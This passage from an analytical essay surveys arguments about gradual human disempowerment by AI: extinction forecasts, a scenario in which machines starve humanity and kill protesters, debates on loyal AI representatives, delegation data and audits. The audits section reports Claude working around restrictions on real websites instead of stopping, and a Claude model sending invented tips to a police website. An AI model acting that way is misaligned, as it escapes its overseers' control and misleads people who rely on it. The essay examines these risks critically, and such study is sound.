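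Unlike the forecasters surveyed earlier, Critch separates sudden extinction from gradual extinction. He gives a 35 percent chance of sudden extinction, in which people lose control of one of the first systems able to do nearly all human work. He gives a 50 percent chance of gradual extinction, which leaves a 15 percent chance of survival. Even on the gradual route, he expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. These figures are one person's judgment and far higher than most, but Critch has thought about the question for years and considers the gradual route more likely than the sudden one.

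### An extinction that nobody intends

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans into five categories, based on who intended the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, an AI system or no one. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates because they consider killing more abrupt and therefore more urgent to prevent.

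In four of the categories the deaths begin with an intention to kill, though not necessarily to kill everyone. For example, a robotics company at war with several governments releases a pathogen after vaccinating its own staff. Only the unintentional category matches the drift argument, and Critch and Tsimerman illustrate it with a story that starts in 2026:

- **2026:** companies use AI for most business correspondence, and customers come to prefer it to dealing with people.
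- **2027:** humanoid robots become common assistants.
- **2028–2029:** people befriend their robots and debate whether they are conscious. Some countries grant robots legal rights, and AI systems eventually hold elected office.
- **2030:** robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon become the main producers, consumers and voters.
- **Afterwards:** covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food. People protest, but they are poor and outnumbered, and machines kill the violent ones "as pests". Within a few years of the end of farming, most of the rest starve.

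The story shows how people could lose their food supply without anyone attacking it. It depends heavily on robots getting votes and property, which voters would have to approve while they still could. Killing protesters is hard to describe as unintentional. The story also requires farming to end everywhere, even on land whose owners would rather farm than sell. Subsistence farmers in remote places might survive even if grain disappeared from world markets.

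A machine economy could reach those farmers by changing the whole planet. The story includes pollution that is poisonous to people but harmless to machines. Waste heat is another possibility, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. By a rough calculation, energy use almost 400 times today's would warm the Earth by about 12°C even without greenhouse gases. An economy whose energy use grew by 10 percent a year would reach that level in about 60 years, and its heat would then double every seven years. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. RAND's researchers thought that making the planet uninhabitable would take a deliberate effort, but they did not consider an economy doing so as a side effect. This is one of the few ways drift could kill the last survivors, though it requires decades of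 growth that no person or government can stop.

### Whether loyal AI could defend people

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum that the problem would mostly disappear if people had AI representatives that were faithful to them. These representatives would explain what a new law meant for their users, warn them of changes that would reduce their influence, and help them use the power they still had. Greenblatt doubts that this kind of disempowerment would cause mass starvation or reach everyone. He worries more about war, engineered diseases, and AI systems that actively work against people.

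*My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, a comment on the post, replies that people often fail to act on good advice, as decades of scientific reports on climate change have shown. Other commenters doubted that representatives would be evenly matched, since a government could run tens of thousands of advanced systems while each citizen had one older model. A labourer whose work had lost all its value would have little to bargain with, however clever the representative. If a government supplied the representatives, it could also require them to put its laws ahead of their users.

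These are good objections to the idea that representatives would keep everyone equally powerful, but preventing extinction requires much less. It would be enough for some people with real power to realize they were about to lose it and act in time. Whether they would succeed probably depends mainly on whether competing groups would find it easier to cooperate once they all had excellent advice. Two rival states might each learn that automating their armies would endanger both, and do it anyway for fear that the other would.

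### Whether a few people would stay in charge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the more likely result is that a small number of people gain extreme power. When AI replaces workers, the profits go to the people who own the companies and machines. If AI systems did earn their own money, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to people. The presidents of the leading countries and the heads of the largest AI companies would have honest AI advisers and would be few enough to make a deal. The guess in the notes is that the disempowerment of all humans by AI that does what its users want is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what they want.

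The notes also outline how everyone could lose out anyway. About 20 companies in several rival blocs compete to sell AI that flatters its users and sometimes pursues its own aims. Buyers do better than their neighbours in the short run, so they come to believe the arrangement is fair and avoid systems that tell them otherwise. A shrinking minority objects. Each buyer gains relative to other people while humanity as a whole loses, which is close to Parfit's fishing village. The notes describe this scenario as more convincing than expected.

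Concentrated power would be a disaster for most people but would not by itself end the species. Keeping everyone alive would be cheap. At a dollar a day each, basic food for 8 billion people costs about $3 trillion a year, or 2 to 3 percent of world output. In an economy ten times as large, it would take less than 0.3 percent at the same prices. A ruler would therefore need only slight goodwill to prevent mass starvation, but people without any influence could not force him to act. A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* argued that the threat is not existential even if one billionaire killed almost everybody else, since he and his followers could still have very rich lives. Another reader found this disgusting. A group that small would also be much closer to extinction than humanity is now.

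### Whether losing power peacefully would be so bad

In a comment on Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett questions whether disempowerment is bad at all. Europe's aristocrats lost most of their relative power during the industrial revolution, yet many lived better than their ancestors because the whole economy had grown. Barnett argues that people could similarly live off investments, as retirees do, and trade with AI systems, whose interests might also matter morally. The law would protect people, as it protects each person today from billions of stronger strangers.

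Ian Turner replied that chimpanzees could not have written a law that kept humans out of their forests. He also asked what would happen if AI systems invested better than people. Suppose people start with 100 units of wealth that grow by 3 percent a year, and AI systems own 1 unit that grows by 10 percent a year:

| Years from now | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99 percent |
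| 70 | 790 | 790 | 50 percent |
| 140 | 6,300 | 620,000 | 1 percent |

After 140 years, people are 63 times as rich, which supports Barnett. But the amount of land is fixed. If its price rose in line with total wealth, land would cost about 6,200 times as much, and people could afford only a hundredth as much of it as they could at the start. They could own advanced machines but be unable to buy a farm. Barnett's peaceful outcome therefore depends on people keeping enough land and energy to live on, and on a much richer party obeying laws it has no need to respect.

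The table also depends on the assumption that AI systems own property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition gives people no reason to allow this, because an owner can let an AI system invest freely and still keep the profits. If people never grant AI systems property rights, human wealth grows at the rate those systems earn, and Turner's problem mostly disappears.

### Whether slow institutions would limit the danger

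In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes are dangerous.

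This is a good reason to doubt a timetable like Critch and Tsimerman's, in which robots go from a novelty to a majority of voters in a few years. It is a weaker objection to the drift argument, which allows for change over centuries. Slow adoption gives people more time to notice a problem but also makes each step easier to accept. Kapoor and colleagues do not want to keep every obstacle to adoption. They think it is a mistake to protect existing institutions for their own sake, and want to reform them and make society more resilient, so that safety does not depend mainly on how well AI behaves.

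Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, assume uninterrupted AI progress. But disempowerment depends on how widely institutions use AI, and they could keep replacing people with it for decades even if it stopped improving.

### How much people have already handed over

The clearest evidence of rapid delegation comes from Anthropic, an AI company. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) that the company had disclosed this share in a securities filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it. Even if they spent a full eight-hour day on review, they would have less than 11 minutes to check what used to be a day's worth of code. They remain in charge, but they can't be checking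 the code as closely as they once checked their own.

Research is also being delegated to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the measurement was also partly delegated to AI. Delegation should be fastest at AI companies, because their staff know the tools best and the companies profit from showing what the tools can do, so these figures are weak evidence of how soon hospitals or courts will follow.

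Job data cover the whole economy but are harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies not hiring, rather than from layoffs. The report names AI as a possible cause, but higher interest rates and overhiring in 2021 and 2022 could also explain part of it.

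Whatever the cause, a lack of entry-level hiring could make delegation to machines harder to undo. A company that stops recruiting beginners keeps its experts for now but will have nobody to replace them in twenty years, whereas a company that dismisses experienced staff can try to rehire them.

### Whether people can take the work back

Skilled people may lose some of their ability quite quickly. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors who examined patients' bowels with a camera at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and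 in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

If AI caused the drop, these doctors became about a fifth less effective on their own within months. But the study was not a randomized trial. The centres carried out many more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones. The researchers also did not test how quickly the doctors would recover their performance if they stopped using AI. The result is worrying, but it comes from one task and does not yet establish a general pattern.

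There is also evidence that institutions can restore a skill they have neglected. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s because satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks. This was easy because textbooks and instructors still existed, and the navy lost little by spending a few hours on the lessons. A bank that wanted to approve all its loans by hand again would need thousands of trained people, and would be slower than every rival while it looked for them. Lock-in could therefore happen while people were still able to learn the work, because nobody would pay to train them.

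### Audits and other corrections

Companies do sometimes give AI systems less freedom after problems emerge. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reported that in July a Claude model sent invented information to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The company took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

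This was a real correction, since the company found a harm, traced it and withdrew a permission it had given. It was also about the easiest kind to make, because cutting off internet access in tests makes them only somewhat less realistic and convenient. A company would lose much of its business if it cut off that access for paying customers.

In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had also agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These dates come from a voluntary White House accord that the companies signed in September. Until the auditors start work, nobody can say how much they will be allowed to see or whether a bad report will change a company's plans.

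Gradual disempowerment can happen through AI systems that work exactly as their owners intend, so audits that can catch systems breaking rules or deceiving their makers could still miss it. An auditor who examined the AI systems at a bank, a newspaper and a tax office might find nothing wrong with any of them, even if together they left people with far less influence than before. To correct this, someone would have to watch the whole economy and have the authority to slow it down, and no company or government has taken on that task.

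### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Responding to an early signal requires agreement on what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition, even for military systems alone. It says Kulveit and colleagues want research on how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, find the thresholds beyond which human influence is badly damaged, and test which countermeasures work. The paper suggests following the same systems over time to try to spot a decline before the worst effects.

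*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). It separately assesses the chance of losing influence permanently, because people who have little influence now could still regain it. Any score would involve value judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. A country where ten people made every decision might score high on human influence even though nearly everyone in it was powerless.

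*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers an exact formula, but only for one person who takes advice from an AI system:

Disempowerment = V(alone) − V(now)

V(alone) is how well the person could have done at the start without the system, and V(now) is how well they can expect to do after relying on it for some time. Both measure success by the person's original goals. If someone could have reached 10 alone but can now expect only 7, the index is 3. If good advice raises the result to 12, the index is −2, and the person has gained. The formula covers people who still want the same things but are less able to get them, but not advice that changes what people want, which may be the more important danger in culture.

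*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. The rate rose over time, and users rated these conversations higher than others. The higher ratings fit premise 2 well, since a company that trained its models to please users could make the problem worse without anyone complaining.

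The study measured the potential for harm in single conversations and did not track what happened to people afterward. It also stresses that taking advice is not a problem in itself, and treats the kind of loss described by Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and widespread. It suggests that the two may be linked, because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams mostly approve whatever the AI proposes, important work could drift away from human values long before machines work by themselves. An organization could test for this by switching off its AI for a week and checking whether its staff still made sensible decisions.
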